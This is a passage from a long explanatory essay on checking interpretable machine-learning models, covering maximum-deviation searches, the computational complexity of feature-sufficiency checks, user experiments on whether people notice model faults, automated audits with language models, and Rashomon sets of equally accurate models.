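In this analysis, making only one of the models interpretable does not help, so a lender can't make an opaque model easier to check by comparing it with a very clear reference. Even the black-box limit depends on the gap between the models changing fairly smoothly, which a reviewer who can only submit queries cannot confirm.

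Neural networks are in between, since reviewers can see every parameter but the structure is much harder to exploit. When Wei and colleagues wrote their paper, methods for verifying networks handled one model at a time, which amounts to using a constant as the reference. Researchers had also mostly tried these methods on small neighbourhoods around individual inputs, whereas a certification set is meant to be much larger.

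### What the method found in real data

The census data came from Adult Income, a standard dataset for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Wei and colleagues compared a GAM with a reference model, an eight-leaf decision tree with 85% accuracy. As they enlarged the certification set, the inputs where the two models differed most began to have capital losses between $1,598 and $1,759, a range where the GAM's curve for capital losses has an odd dip.

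People who report capital losses on their tax returns usually have high incomes, so the dip looks like an accident of the data. A careful person might have spotted it by looking at the curve, but the search found it without anyone having to look there first, which would matter more in a model with hundreds of curves.

The same search found that the models disagree about an unusual group of people. The tree gave a 99.6% chance of a high income to married people with a good education and large capital gains. Within that group, the GAM's estimate was lowest for someone aged 17 to 23 who worked no more than about 20 hours a week without pay. Both estimates have a sensible explanation, but the data probably contain too few such people to show which is right. Wei and colleagues suggest that a disagreement like this may be a reason to be careful with both models, or to have the system make no prediction.

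The boxes around real inputs also allow impossible combinations, such as a woman recorded as a husband. Some of the worst cases contained these, but they contributed little to the gap.

The second study used American mortgage applications from 2018. The reference was again an eight-leaf tree. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on approved and on denied applications, was 70.9%, while the best GAMs reached about 72%. Wei and colleagues imagined that experts had already judged the tree sensible and were considering replacing it with a GAM.

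The applicants for whom the GAM's predicted chance of approval most exceeded the tree's all had debt payments above 52% of income and had requested preapproval, an early decision from the lender. The tree predicted a low chance because of their debt, but in the GAM the preapproval request outweighed the debt. An expert might well decide that the tree's rejections were correct.

The expert might come to the opposite conclusion about the applicants whose GAM estimates fell furthest below the tree's. These applicants were all in one leaf of the tree, which contained the less clear-cut cases and gave them all a 65.2% chance of approval. The GAM gave its lowest estimates to people in that leaf with low incomes, cheap properties, loans as large as the property's value, and debt payments at the leaf's upper limit of 52%. Treating these people differently from the rest of the leaf seems reasonable,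 so here the large gap exposed a weakness in the reference tree.

Wei and colleagues therefore treat a large deviation as a reason to investigate, not as proof of harm. They also think that simply picking the model with the smallest maximum deviation would be too simplistic. A developer could reduce the deviation to zero by copying the reference model, but would then gain nothing from the new data.

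The experiments show the benefit of going beyond a test set. For the GAM and logistic regression, the maximum deviation was larger when the test applicants' features could vary than among the real applicants alone. On both datasets, it jumped when the boxes became big enough for categories, such as the type of credit score, to change as well. For the single trees, the maximum deviation stayed the same as the boxes grew.

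Complexity affected maximum deviation more in some models than in others. On the census data, trees with nine or ten leaves had a maximum deviation of only 0.114, and it remained moderate up to 26 leaves. Beyond a certain size, trees and logistic regression models stopped becoming more accurate, but their maximum deviation, and so the risk of using them, kept rising. Making the GAM's curves more detailed had much less effect on its maximum deviation.

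### Which features can ever matter

A reviewer may also want to know whether a feature can ever change a decision. For example, a lender may have to show that it never uses an applicant's sex, or an engineer may want to know whether a broken sensor could affect the output. This can be surprisingly hard to determine for linear models, despite their simplicity.

Suppose a lender gives points for three yes-or-no facts. Owning a home is a, having a steady job is b and being an existing customer is c, and each is 1 for yes or 0 for no. The rule is:

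approve if 4a + 2b + c is at least 4

A homeowner scores at least 4 whatever the other answers are, and anyone else scores at most 3, so home ownership alone determines the decision. Jobs and past custom never change it, although someone glancing at the weights would conclude that a job counts half as much as a home.

If the threshold is lowered to 3, an applicant without a home can qualify with both a job and past custom, but not with only one of them. All three facts then affect the decision, although the weights haven't changed.

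Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, use the term global sufficient reason for a set of features that always settles the decision. In symbols, a set S is a global sufficient reason if

f(x_S; z_rest) = f(x) for every x and every z

The left-hand side is the decision for an applicant who takes the features in S from x and the rest from z. The smallest global sufficient reason is a alone when the threshold is 4, and a, b and c together when it is 3.

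A local sufficient reason explains the decision for only one applicant. With the threshold at 3, owning a home is enough to explain any homeowner's approval. If someone answers no to everything, their refusal has two equally short explanations. Having no home and no job guarantees a refusal, and so does having no home and not being an existing customer.

A single decision can have many local explanations. If a rule approves anyone with at least 10 out of 20 points in their favour, an applicant with all 20 has 184,756 equally short explanations, one for each way of choosing 10 points. By contrast, Bassan and colleagues prove that a model has only one minimal global sufficient reason.

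If changing a feature by itself would flip the decision for even one applicant, every global sufficient reason has to include that feature. A feature that would never flip a decision by itself can be left out. All such features can be left out together, because changing them one at a time never changes the decision. So a computer can check each feature once, in any order, and will always end up with the same set.

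How long each check takes depends on the type of model. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, had proposed comparing models by how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about them, and had worked out the cost of the smallest local explanations. Bassan and colleagues added the global ones:

| Type of model | Smallest explanation of one decision | Smallest global sufficient reason |
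|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Decision tree | NP-complete | Polynomial time |
| Neural network | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

Polynomial time means the work grows at a manageable rate as the model gets bigger. Every known method for solving NP-complete and coNP-complete problems can take exponentially long. A "yes" answer to an NP problem has a short proof, as does a "no" answer to a coNP problem. For example, two applicants who agree on every feature in a set but get different decisions prove that the answer to "Is this set sufficient?" is "no". Computer scientists believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still.

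For trees, the global check again compares pairs of leaves. A set of features isn't sufficient if one leaf leads to approval, another leads to refusal, and an applicant in the first could match an applicant in the second on every feature in the set. In the lender's original tree, the last two leaves have the same conditions on debt and missed payments, but one gives 55% and the other 25%. The cut-off for lending is 50%, so income can change the decision. If the 55% were 45%, both leaves would lead to refusal, and income could never change a decision even though the tree would still test it.

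For linear models, the difficulty comes from the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. Being an existing customer is worth one point, so it matters only if somebody's other points can total exactly one less than the threshold. If the threshold is 4, the other points must total 3. Homes and jobs can only give totals of 0, 2, 4 or 6, so being an existing customer never matters. If the threshold is 3, the other points must total 2, which a job gives by itself, so being an existing customer can matter.

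Anyone can do this in their head with two other features, but with 60 there are more than 10^18 combinations, and every known method takes exponential work in some cases.

In practice, many linear models are easier to check than this suggests. If there are 60 features and each weight is a whole number from 1 to 100, the total can't exceed 6,000, and a computer can easily list which totals are reachable. Checking can be hard only when the weights have many digits, so a hospital's risk score with small whole-number points is easy to check, but a regression with long decimal coefficients might not be.

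Because there is only one minimal set, a computer can find it for a neural network with one verification query per feature. Each query checks whether changing that feature alone can ever change the decision, and can still be very slow for a large network. By contrast, finding the smallest explanation of a single decision can take exponentially many queries.

These results measure how much work it takes to answer a precise question about a model, not how well a person understands it.

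### Later results

The rule about homes and jobs used yes-or-no facts, which matters because the type of feature can change how hard a check is. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that, for GAMs, checking whether a feature never matters is coNP-complete when features take discrete values but easy when they vary continuously and the curves are smooth.

Suppose a, b and c in the same rule can each be anything from 0 to 1, and the threshold is 4 again. An applicant with a = 0.9 has 3.6 points, so either b or c can push the total past the threshold. The total can no longer jump from 3 to 4, and every feature with a nonzero weight can change the decision for some applicant. An appendix to the 2024 paper by Bassan and colleagues states that the hardness result for linear models also holds for continuous features. That conflicts with the later finding, which covers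 linear models because a straight line is a smooth curve. The later finding seems to be correct.

The 2025 paper also covers explanations of single decisions by GAMs. As with maximum deviation, the main step is to find the highest and lowest value of each curve. This is easy for the smooth curves that statisticians traditionally use, or when a feature has a short list of possible values. It can be intractable when each curve is a neural network. Reading the highest point off a plot isn't enough, because the plot is drawn from a selection of values and a proof also has to cover the values in between.

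Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, found that explaining an ensemble's single decisions stays hard even if every member is tiny. Combining just two linear models makes several kinds of explanation intractable. For ensembles of trees, a computer can answer most of the explanation questions in polynomial time if the number of trees is fixed, because this limits the number of leaf combinations. Three trees with 100 leaves each have a million combinations, whereas 100 trees with three leaves each have about 5 × 10^47.

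So on computational grounds, a developer should prefer a few deep trees to many shallow ones. A person who has to read the trees might prefer shallow ones, though perhaps not if there are a hundred of them.

Researchers have also looked for models that are more flexible than a plain GAM but still allow proofs. Neural additive models are GAMs whose curves are small neural networks. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) gave a method for finding the smallest explanation of a single decision with a number of verification queries that grows only in line with the number of features. Refaeli and colleagues then proved that when some terms depend on several features at once, the problem can become as hard as it is for an ordinary neural network, even if no term involves more than a fixed number of features.

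They also found two ways around this. One is to use only a few such terms, with limited overlap between their features. The other is to accept a stricter kind of explanation that treats each term separately, as in the example where the real total was 1 and the separate minimum was −4. Such an explanation is always valid but may include more features than necessary. On nine benchmarks, their methods gave much smaller explanations than the standard approach, and the models were much more accurate than plain neural additive models.

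A practical weakness of global sufficient reasons is that they often include nearly every feature, because one unusual applicant is enough to keep a feature in the set. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) studies a looser version, in which the chosen features only have to settle the decision with a certain average probability. Suppose all eight combinations of answers are equally common in the rule with a threshold of 3. If we pick an applicant at random, keep their answer about owning a home, and redraw the other two answers, the decision stays the same 81% of the time. By this standard, home ownership alone is a good summary of the rule, although all three facts can affect the decision.

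The looser version is also easier to compute. For any model, including a neural network, a computer can find in polynomial time a set of features from which none can be dropped, if the probabilities come from a fixed dataset. The equivalent problem for a single decision is NP-hard even for a decision tree. But the guarantee depends on that dataset. If a lender used last year's applications and all of them came from salaried people, the summary might be wrong for a self-employed applicant.

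## What people notice when they are shown a clear model

A computer can search a decision tree or a GAM for its worst cases, but most people who receive a readable model will only look at it. The second premise of the safety argument is that they will notice what is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, using four experiments with 3,800 people in total. They preregistered all four, recording their hypotheses before collecting any data.

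### The first apartment experiment

The participants, recruited through a website for small paid tasks, estimated the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with a model's help. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and its number of bedrooms and bathrooms. Some had a model that used two of these facts, and others had one that used all eight. About half of each group saw the model's coefficients (the fixed weights it gives to each fact), and the rest saw only its predictions.

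The two-feature model was a linear formula:

price = −$260,000 + $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet

The eight-feature model kept these three numbers and added weights for the other six facts. The two models were almost equally accurate, and the researchers chose apartments for which both models gave the same prediction to the nearest $100,000, with one exception. So any difference in behavior between the groups had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

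The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 of whom worked without a model. Everyone practised on ten apartments, seeing what each had sold for, and then priced twelve more. For each of the twelve, people with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

On the ten ordinary apartments in this test, people who saw the two coefficients were the best at guessing the model's predictions. But their own estimates were, on average, about as far from the model's predictions as those of people with the hidden eight-feature model. The model priced ordinary apartments better than participants did, so the average participant would have been more accurate if they had accepted every prediction. People who saw all eight coefficients were the worst at guessing the model's predictions, behind even those who saw none.

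The last two apartments were unusual. The researchers chose them to exploit the large bathroom coefficient. This is how the two-feature model priced them, with an ordinary apartment from the practice round for comparison:

| Apartment | Model's price | Sale price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bedroom, 1 bathroom, 750 sq ft | $840,000 | $849,000 |
| 1 bedroom, 2 bathrooms, 750 sq ft | $1,190,000 | $649,000 |
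| 1 bedroom, 3 bathrooms, 726 sq ft | $1,516,000 | None (invented) |

The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, whatever else the apartment has. This works well enough for ordinary apartments, presumably because those with more bathrooms usually have more bedrooms too. But the buyer of a one-bedroom apartment has little use for a third bathroom, and the model still adds the full $350,000 for it. It adds $1,050,000 for the three bathrooms and $726,000 for the floor area, then subtracts $260,000, which gives $1,516,000. The eight-feature model made the same mistake even though it took bedrooms into account, because a linear model can't make the value of a bathroom depend on the number of bedrooms.

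On average, every group given a model priced the three-bathroom apartment higher than people who had none. Among people with a model, those who saw its coefficients corrected its mistake less than those who didn't. The paper's statistical tables imply that their estimates were about $37,000 closer to the model's, while individual estimates typically varied by nearly $200,000. The harm was therefore small, but the result was the opposite of what one would expect if a clear model helped people catch its mistakes.

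The evidence from the two-bathroom apartment was less consistent. People who saw the coefficients didn't stay significantly closer to the model, although their estimates of the sale price were less accurate in an analysis the researchers hadn't planned in advance.

### Lower prices, first guesses and a warning

New York prices might have confused people who lived elsewhere, so the researchers divided all the prices by ten for a second experiment with 750 new participants. The results were much the same. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw the coefficients again corrected the model less, this time by about $7,000 on a prediction of roughly $150,000.

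In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced all twelve apartments before they knew that there would be a model. They then saw the model's predictions and could revise their estimates. This allowed the researchers to calculate the "weight of advice":

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $700,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $850,000 has moved halfway, so the weight on the prediction is 0.5. People gave about the same weight to the clear two-feature model, the hidden eight-feature model, and the hidden model when the researchers described it as a human expert.

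This time, people who saw the coefficients were no worse at correcting the unusual apartments, possibly because they had already looked at each apartment and formed an opinion before the model could distract them. A pilot study, in which people priced each apartment just before seeing the model's prediction for it, shows why the order matters. Those who had seen the two coefficients on earlier apartments gave first estimates closer to the model's. They had apparently started to price apartments the way the model did, which makes it harder to notice when the model's rule fails.

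The fourth experiment, with 800 people, tested a warning. Everyone had the two-feature model, with its coefficients either shown or hidden. Half of them saw a red notice above each unusual apartment that pointed out its odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take it into account. The experiment also included an even stranger apartment, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 350 square feet, which the model priced at $1,140,000.

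Without the notice, people who saw the coefficients were again worse at correcting the model than people who didn't. The notice moved both groups further from the model's prediction and essentially eliminated the difference between them.

### Does information overload explain it?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the coefficients gave people too much to look at, so they did not notice that the apartment was odd. The effect of the notice fits this explanation, and so does the poor performance on ordinary apartments of people who saw eight coefficients.

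They also considered anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, people wrote down a guess at the model's prediction before giving their own estimate. Those who knew the coefficients could work out that the prediction would be high, so they started from a high number. Those who didn't tended to guess too low, because they assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout. Anchoring can't fully explain the result, because the fourth experiment left out the guessing step and people still did worse when they saw the coefficients.

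But two coefficients and a constant seem too little information to overload people. If the amount of information were the problem, people who saw eight coefficients should have been clearly worse at correcting the model's prediction for the three-bathroom apartment than people who saw two. In the first experiment, the number of features made no significant difference. In the second, the difference was only just statistically significant, and the researchers saw no strong effect.

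Another possibility is that the coefficients made the high price seem reasonable. Seeing that the model adds $350,000 for each of three bathrooms gives people an explanation for a $1.5 million price they might otherwise question. Before the first experiment, the researchers had recognised that people might follow a model more when they understand how it reaches its predictions. The notice doesn't show which explanation is right, because it included an instruction to act on the odd layout as well as pointing it out. A better test of whether people missed the layout would be to record where they looked, or to ask them afterwards how many bedrooms the apartment had.

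Whatever the explanation, the warning worked, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to detect unusual cases and alert users. Such a detector would need to use more than the first model's inputs. The two-feature model uses only bathrooms and floor area, so a detector limited to those might miss the two-bathroom apartment, which is odd mainly because it has one bedroom. The experiment's warnings also appeared on every unusual apartment and on no others. People might start to ignore a detector that often raised false alarms.

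They also suggest asking people for their own estimate first, and hiding the coefficients until someone asks for them.

These experiments are limited as evidence about safety reviews. The participants weren't property experts, and they were asked to estimate the price of a single apartment, not to look for faults in the model. A reviewer examines the model itself, usually before anyone relies on it. The researchers did this when they designed the experiment. They read the coefficients, saw that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and made up an apartment to exploit the mistake. They point out that this would have been harder with a black box. Seeing the formula therefore helped them find a weakness, although it slightly hindered participants who were trying to price an apartment.

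### Data scientists and planted faults

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted high incomes from the Adult Income census data, which Wei and colleagues also used. The researchers had planted faults in the data, based on problems that data scientists had described in interviews.

Six participants used a GAM and could see its curves. The other five had a black box, an ensemble of decision trees, with plots from a post hoc method called SHAP. For each prediction, SHAP gives every feature a share of the credit, and averaging these shares over many predictions gives a picture of the whole model. Both groups then answered questions that directed them to each problem:

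| Problem | How many noticed |
|---|---|
| The age of 10% of high earners replaced with 38, the average age | 4 of 11 |
| One type of employer listed under three different names | 1 of 11 |
| Two features containing the same information about education | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours sorted into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| Data from 1994, with a question about using the model today | 10 of 11 |
| Only 20 wrong predictions from which to suggest improvements | 8 of 11 |

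Most people answered the last two questions correctly, but those mainly tested general judgement. The first four required them to find something suspicious in the data or the plots, and they did so in only 11 of 44 attempts, even though any expression of confusion or suspicion counted.

The false ages produced a sharp spike at 38 in the plots. One participant with the GAM saw it and remarked, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." This person assumed that the spike must be right because the tool showed it, so a less crowded display wouldn't have helped. On average, participants rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

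A follow-up survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience used the same data and models. About half saw plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. This made people less confident that the model was reasonable, especially if they had the GAM. But few expressed suspicion in writing, and they rated the model no less ready for use. Across the whole survey, about two-thirds rated its readiness above the midpoint.

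Many participants couldn't read the plots properly. Only 1.9% accurately described what the vertical axis of a single feature's plot meant, and almost half didn't understand it at all. People with more experience of machine learning read the plots more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model.

GAM users answered more factual questions correctly than SHAP users and found the task less demanding. *NODE-GAM* (2021) cites this as evidence that people can interpret GAMs, along with earlier studies in which doctors could interpret them and users found more patterns with them than with decision trees. These results are fair evidence that GAMs are easier to read than the alternatives, but they don't show that readers find faults. When Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested this directly, most readers didn't find the faults.

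### When practitioners do the work themselves

The 2020 study had no group without interpretability tools, so it couldn't show whether the tools had helped. A larger preregistered experiment by Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), reported in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, could test this. They gave 119 practitioners the income data with two of the same faults, the false ages and the duplicated education feature. One group had an ordinary programming notebook and had to find or write code for any plots they wanted. The others had ready-made plots or an interactive dashboard. Everyone answered five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model.

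| What participants had | Average score | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Notebook without interpretability tools | 59% | 20 minutes |
| GAM plots | 44% | 4 minutes |
| SHAP plots | 42% | 5 minutes |
| Dashboard using a GAM | 41% | 3 minutes |
| Dashboard using SHAP | 42% | 5 minutes |

Each question had five options, two of which counted as correct, so someone who picked at random would score 40% on average. People with the tools scored barely higher than that, which makes their scores worse than they look. They often chose wrong options that the researchers had written to match whatever stood out most in a plot, or a common assumption about income, so they weren't really guessing.

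People found the dashboards harder to use than the plain plots and scored no better with them. One participant called the interface "extremely burdensome to navigate". The researchers had hoped that letting people change inputs and compare cases would make them think more carefully.

The researchers think the tools encouraged people to accept the first answer that seemed good enough. People without the tools spent several times as long on the questions, read more documentation and wrote more code of their own. The difference in time supports the researchers' explanation, but it also makes the comparison harder to interpret, because the experiment can't show how well someone would do with GAM plots after studying them for 20 minutes. The questions also tested how well people understood the data and the model, which isn't the same as finding the planted faults.

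A small study suggests that reading the plots thoroughly may help. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists use SHAP plots to explore a model of who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. The novices went through all the plots and then answered 81% of the questions correctly. The experts skimmed the plots for what was relevant to their own hypotheses and answered 74% correctly. With so few people, the gap could easily be due to chance, but the experts' experience didn't give them an obvious advantage. This matters because a safety review relies on experts reading carefully.

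Experts can find and repair faults when they have time and know the subject well. In *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026), engineers examined a GAM that predicts where the ground will slide sideways in an earthquake. They found parts of its curves and two-feature surfaces that made no physical sense, and replaced them. Their first rule for choosing what to replace mostly changed places where the scores were close to zero and left the obvious fault in one surface. A second rule, which compared each discrepancy with the surface's whole range, worked better. Like the pneumonia model's asthma rule, this case shows that such repairs are possible. It can't show how many faults the engineers missed, because nobody had planted faults and kept a list to check against.

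### Which presentations help people see bias

Some experiments have tested whether people without technical training notice that a model is unfair. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam. It predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass.

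The 83 participants each judged eight candidates after seeing the model's predictions. One group saw the candidate's profile, the prediction and basic information about where the model came from. A second group also saw statistics about the model's accuracy. A third saw all of this and charts that compared the candidate with others, along with short profiles of similar candidates. All the extra information was true, but none of it revealed the rule. A model that passed everybody would have scored 94.8%, so the accuracy of 93.7% was less impressive than it sounded.

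People who saw everything agreed with the model 83% of the time, compared with 70% in the other two groups. In the group that saw the least, 43% mentioned possible problems with race or gender, and the share was lower in the groups that saw more. No participant described the rule correctly.

One sentence would have described the whole model to them, and most people who read that sentence would surely have objected. The experiment is therefore a warning about what organisations show people in the name of transparency, because a long display can look complete and still leave out the one fact that matters. It doesn't count against showing people the model itself.

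The way an explanation is presented also affects what people notice. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) reports studies in which 818 people without machine-learning expertise looked at explanations of individual loan decisions. Stating explicitly how much each feature had affected the decision improved people's understanding and helped them detect bias, though the effect on bias detection was small. Using fewer visual elements also made people more likely to perceive bias, even when they understood the model no better. The researchers could also make people less likely to perceive bias by changing only the design, while the model stayed just as biased.

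These were local explanations, and a chart of a whole model's bias may be harder to understand. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a study of parole decisions, piloted a chart that showed a model's overall bias and how much each feature contributed to it. The handful of participants understood both, but struggled with the part that explained what the bias would mean in practice. The researchers didn't have access to the real parole model, so they filled the charts with random numbers. The pilot therefore shows that people can read such a chart, but not that it would reveal a real model's faults.

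In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what explanations European data protection law should require, experts said that SHAP plots of a whole credit model didn't help them understand it. One expert suspected that a plot was misleading because it seemed to suggest that moving money from savings to a checking account would improve someone's chance of getting credit. The suspicion was reasonable, but the plot may have accurately shown a silly rule in the model, and the expert couldn't tell from the plot alone.

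Other experiments have found little effect either way. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), people forecast demand for rental bikes with either a black box or a model whose curves they could see. Those who saw the curves made slightly smaller errors, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. *Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations* (2024) tested explanations, at different levels of detail, of a model that turns ordinary questions into database queries. People were about equally good at telling the model's correct outputs from its incorrect ones regardless of how detailed the explanation was.

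Showing people less at first might help, as Springer and Whittaker (2018) argue in *Progressive Disclosure*. They built a program that judged how positive or negative a piece of writing was. One version showed only an overall rating, and the other also coloured each word by its effect on the rating. People expected the more detailed version to work better but changed their minds after using it, perhaps because the colours distracted them. Springer and Whittaker recommend starting with simple feedback and adding detail later. They count it as a benefit that simple feedback can hide the system's errors while users learn how it works. Hiding errors may make a program more pleasant to use, but a safety reviewer needs to see them.

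### Software that looks for the faults

Planted faults aren't always hard to find. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), researchers planted one flaw in each of 24 medical models. Some flaws reversed the effect of a risk factor, so that a condition that should raise a patient's predicted risk lowered it. A large language model then audited each medical model three times. It could submit made-up patients and see the predictions, but it couldn't look inside the model. It found the flaw in 69 of the 72 audits. The three misses were all on the same model, whose flaw was the weakest of the reversals. In all but one of the successful audits, it listed the planted flaw first.

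This result weakens the idea that people need to read a model to discover that it has learned something backwards. It isn't a direct comparison with the data scientists, who had different faults to find and much less time for systematic checks. The language model was also looking for faults from the start and could keep testing one risk factor after another.

*Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues, 2024) showed that language models can also describe a GAM's curves and help to debug it. A reviewer could ask a language model for a list of suspicious features before looking at the plots, which would serve much the same purpose as the red notice above the odd apartments. The reviewer would still have to judge each item, since the reports that found the planted flaw in the medical audits typically listed four problems.

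The researchers also wrote an ordinary audit program without a language model, which found all 24 flaws. It could detect the reversed risk factors because they had given it a list of established factors to check against. Nobody could write such a list for a little-studied condition.

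## Why a readable model can still be wrong about new cases

A reviewer who understands every curve in a GAM can work out what the model will output for any input, including inputs nobody has tested. But she can't tell from the formula alone whether that output will be right, because that depends on facts the formula doesn't contain. The imaginary lender's three models, for example, were all readable, yet they gave the same applicant 10%, 45% and 91%.

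In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, a language model was good at describing what medical prediction models did. It also proposed relationships that nobody had expected, but only about one in nine of these held in later patients. The prediction models' own strongest interactions held about as often, which was only twice the rate for random pairs. So even a perfect description of those interactions would have been a poor guide to future patients.

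Testing measures whether a model's outputs are right, but only for familiar cases and only if nobody used the test data to choose the model, as Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain in *Reliability in Machine Learning*. Their example of a change in distribution is COVID-19, where the virus mutated and many of the early symptoms lost their predictive value. A readable rule based on those symptoms would have looked just as sensible after the change.

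### Data that fit several rules

Suppose a machine has two temperature sensors, a and b, mounted side by side. In all the training data they give the same reading, and the correct fan speed is twice that reading. The simple rules 2a, 2b and a + b all fit this data perfectly, and they will also get perfect scores on any test in which the sensors agree.

One day *a* reads 1 and *b* reads 0. The rules give 2, 0 and 1. If *b* has failed, the right answer is 2, and if *a* has failed, it is 0. Neither the formulas nor more data of the same kind can show which answer is right. Any rule of the form *wa* + (2 − *w*)*b* fits the data, including 100*a* − 98*b*, which would set the fan speed to 100 in this case.

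A training method still has to produce one rule. A method that penalises large squared weights will produce a + b, because 1² + 1² is less than 2² + 0². A method that uses as few features as possible will produce 2a or 2b. If it produces 2a, sensor b is missing because of the training method, so a reader can't infer from the rule that b doesn't matter.

### Equally accurate models with different curves

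Real features are rarely identical, but they often overlap enough to cause the same problem. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) compared nine ways of training a GAM on ten datasets. Five of the methods had average AUCs between 86.4% and 86.6%, so accuracy gave almost no reason to prefer one, but their curves were often very different.

One dataset covered 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and recorded whether they reoffended. A GAM made of smooth curves, called splines, showed a strong effect of race, while a slightly more accurate GAM showed almost none. Predicted risk also rose steeply with length of stay in the spline model, but stayed flat in a third model of similar accuracy.

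The method that found almost no effect of race builds its model from small trees, at each step adding a tree for the feature that most reduces the error. It therefore gives little weight to a feature if stronger, correlated features contain much of the same information. Another version of the method, which takes the features in turn, gave race a larger effect. So a flat curve for race is weak evidence that a model treats racial groups alike, because the curves for other features may still lead it to treat them differently.

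The choice of method can also affect small groups more than it affects the overall score. On the census income data, the method that favours strong features had a 5% higher loss (a measure of prediction error) overall than the version that uses each feature in turn. For the 271 people whose race was recorded as "other", its loss was 19% higher.

Chang and colleagues also generated artificial outcomes from known curves to see which methods could recover them. Methods tended to do best on data generated by a model of their own type. In real intensive care data, the tree-based methods had found dips in the risk of death near systolic blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225. The researchers suggested that these dips occur because doctors treat patients more aggressively above those thresholds. But that finding is less convincing because the same methods produced sudden changes at 175 and 225 in the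 artificial data, even when the true curve was smooth.

Comparing a few methods shows only a few of the possible models. A Rashomon set contains every model of a given type that is nearly as good as the best one, for example all those with a loss within 1% of the lowest possible. In *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023) approximate this set for GAMs with step-shaped curves. They treat each model's list of step heights as a point in a space with one dimension per step. Near the best model, the loss rises roughly with the square of the distance in any direction, so the good models fill a region shaped roughly like an ellipsoid. A computer can quickly draw samples from an ellipsoid or search it for a model with a particular property.

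Some conclusions hold throughout the set. In data on diabetes, blood glucose was the most important feature in every good model. Other conclusions depend on which model is trained. One of the intensive care features is the PF ratio, which measures how well a patient's lungs move oxygen into the blood. A GAM showed a deep dip in risk at a ratio of about 330. When Zhong and colleagues sampled 10,000 good models, 7,012 had a downward jump there, and some of the others had an upward jump. They suggest that the step, with only about 0.012% of the data, contained too few patients to determine the jump's direction.

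Chang and colleagues had explained what seems to be the same dip differently. Doctors often don't measure the PF ratio in healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data had filled in the missing values with the average, 332, so that number became a sign of good health. If this is right, many patients should have that value, but 0.012% of the 24,508 patients in Chang and colleagues' version of the data is only about three people. Perhaps the later study's step was narrow and next to 332. Both explanations sound reasonable, and a reader couldn't choose between them by looking at the curve.

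Decision trees have the same problem. *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025) notes that trees of similar accuracy can disagree in specific regions of the input space. Finding all the good trees used to take a lot of memory and time, but Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, report an algorithm that regularly finds almost all of them with a small fraction of both. A lender could use it to identify applicants whose results depend on an arbitrary choice between trees.

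Agreement among the good models is less informative than disagreement because the models all learned from the same data. That data may be as misleading as the pneumonia records were about asthma.

### Missing causes

The earthquake model that engineers repaired, which was trained on data from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake, shows how a missing feature can reverse a curve. Shallow groundwater should make the ground more likely to slide, because it saturates more of the soil that can liquefy. But where groundwater was less than 0.7 metres below the surface, the model's curve lowered the predicted risk. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* traces this to 21 training sites with such shallow water, only two of which had slid. The engineers suspect that these sites had a more stable type of soil, which the model couldn't take into account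 because soil type wasn't one of its features.

For example, suppose shallow water really adds 2 to a site's score and firm soil subtracts 4. If all the shallow-water sites in the data have firm soil and none of the others do, a model without a soil feature will learn that shallow water subtracts 2. Its predictions will be correct for sites like those in the data, but at a new site with shallow water and loose soil, it will subtract 2 when it should add 2.

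The curve would look the same if shallow water really protected the ground. An engineer needs some knowledge of physics to tell that it doesn't. Grote and colleagues point out that in many fields, people know too little about causes to say which patterns will hold in new conditions.

### Beyond the last training value

A model also has to return something for values higher or lower than any in its training data, and what it returns depends on the model's form. Suppose a car's braking distance in feet is the square of its speed in miles per hour, divided by 20. Engineers test it at 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 mph and record distances of 20, 45, 80, 125 and 180 feet. They then fit three models:

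- A tree with one leaf for all speeds above 45 mph, which returns the average of the last two distances.
- A step-shaped curve with a separate step for each tested speed.
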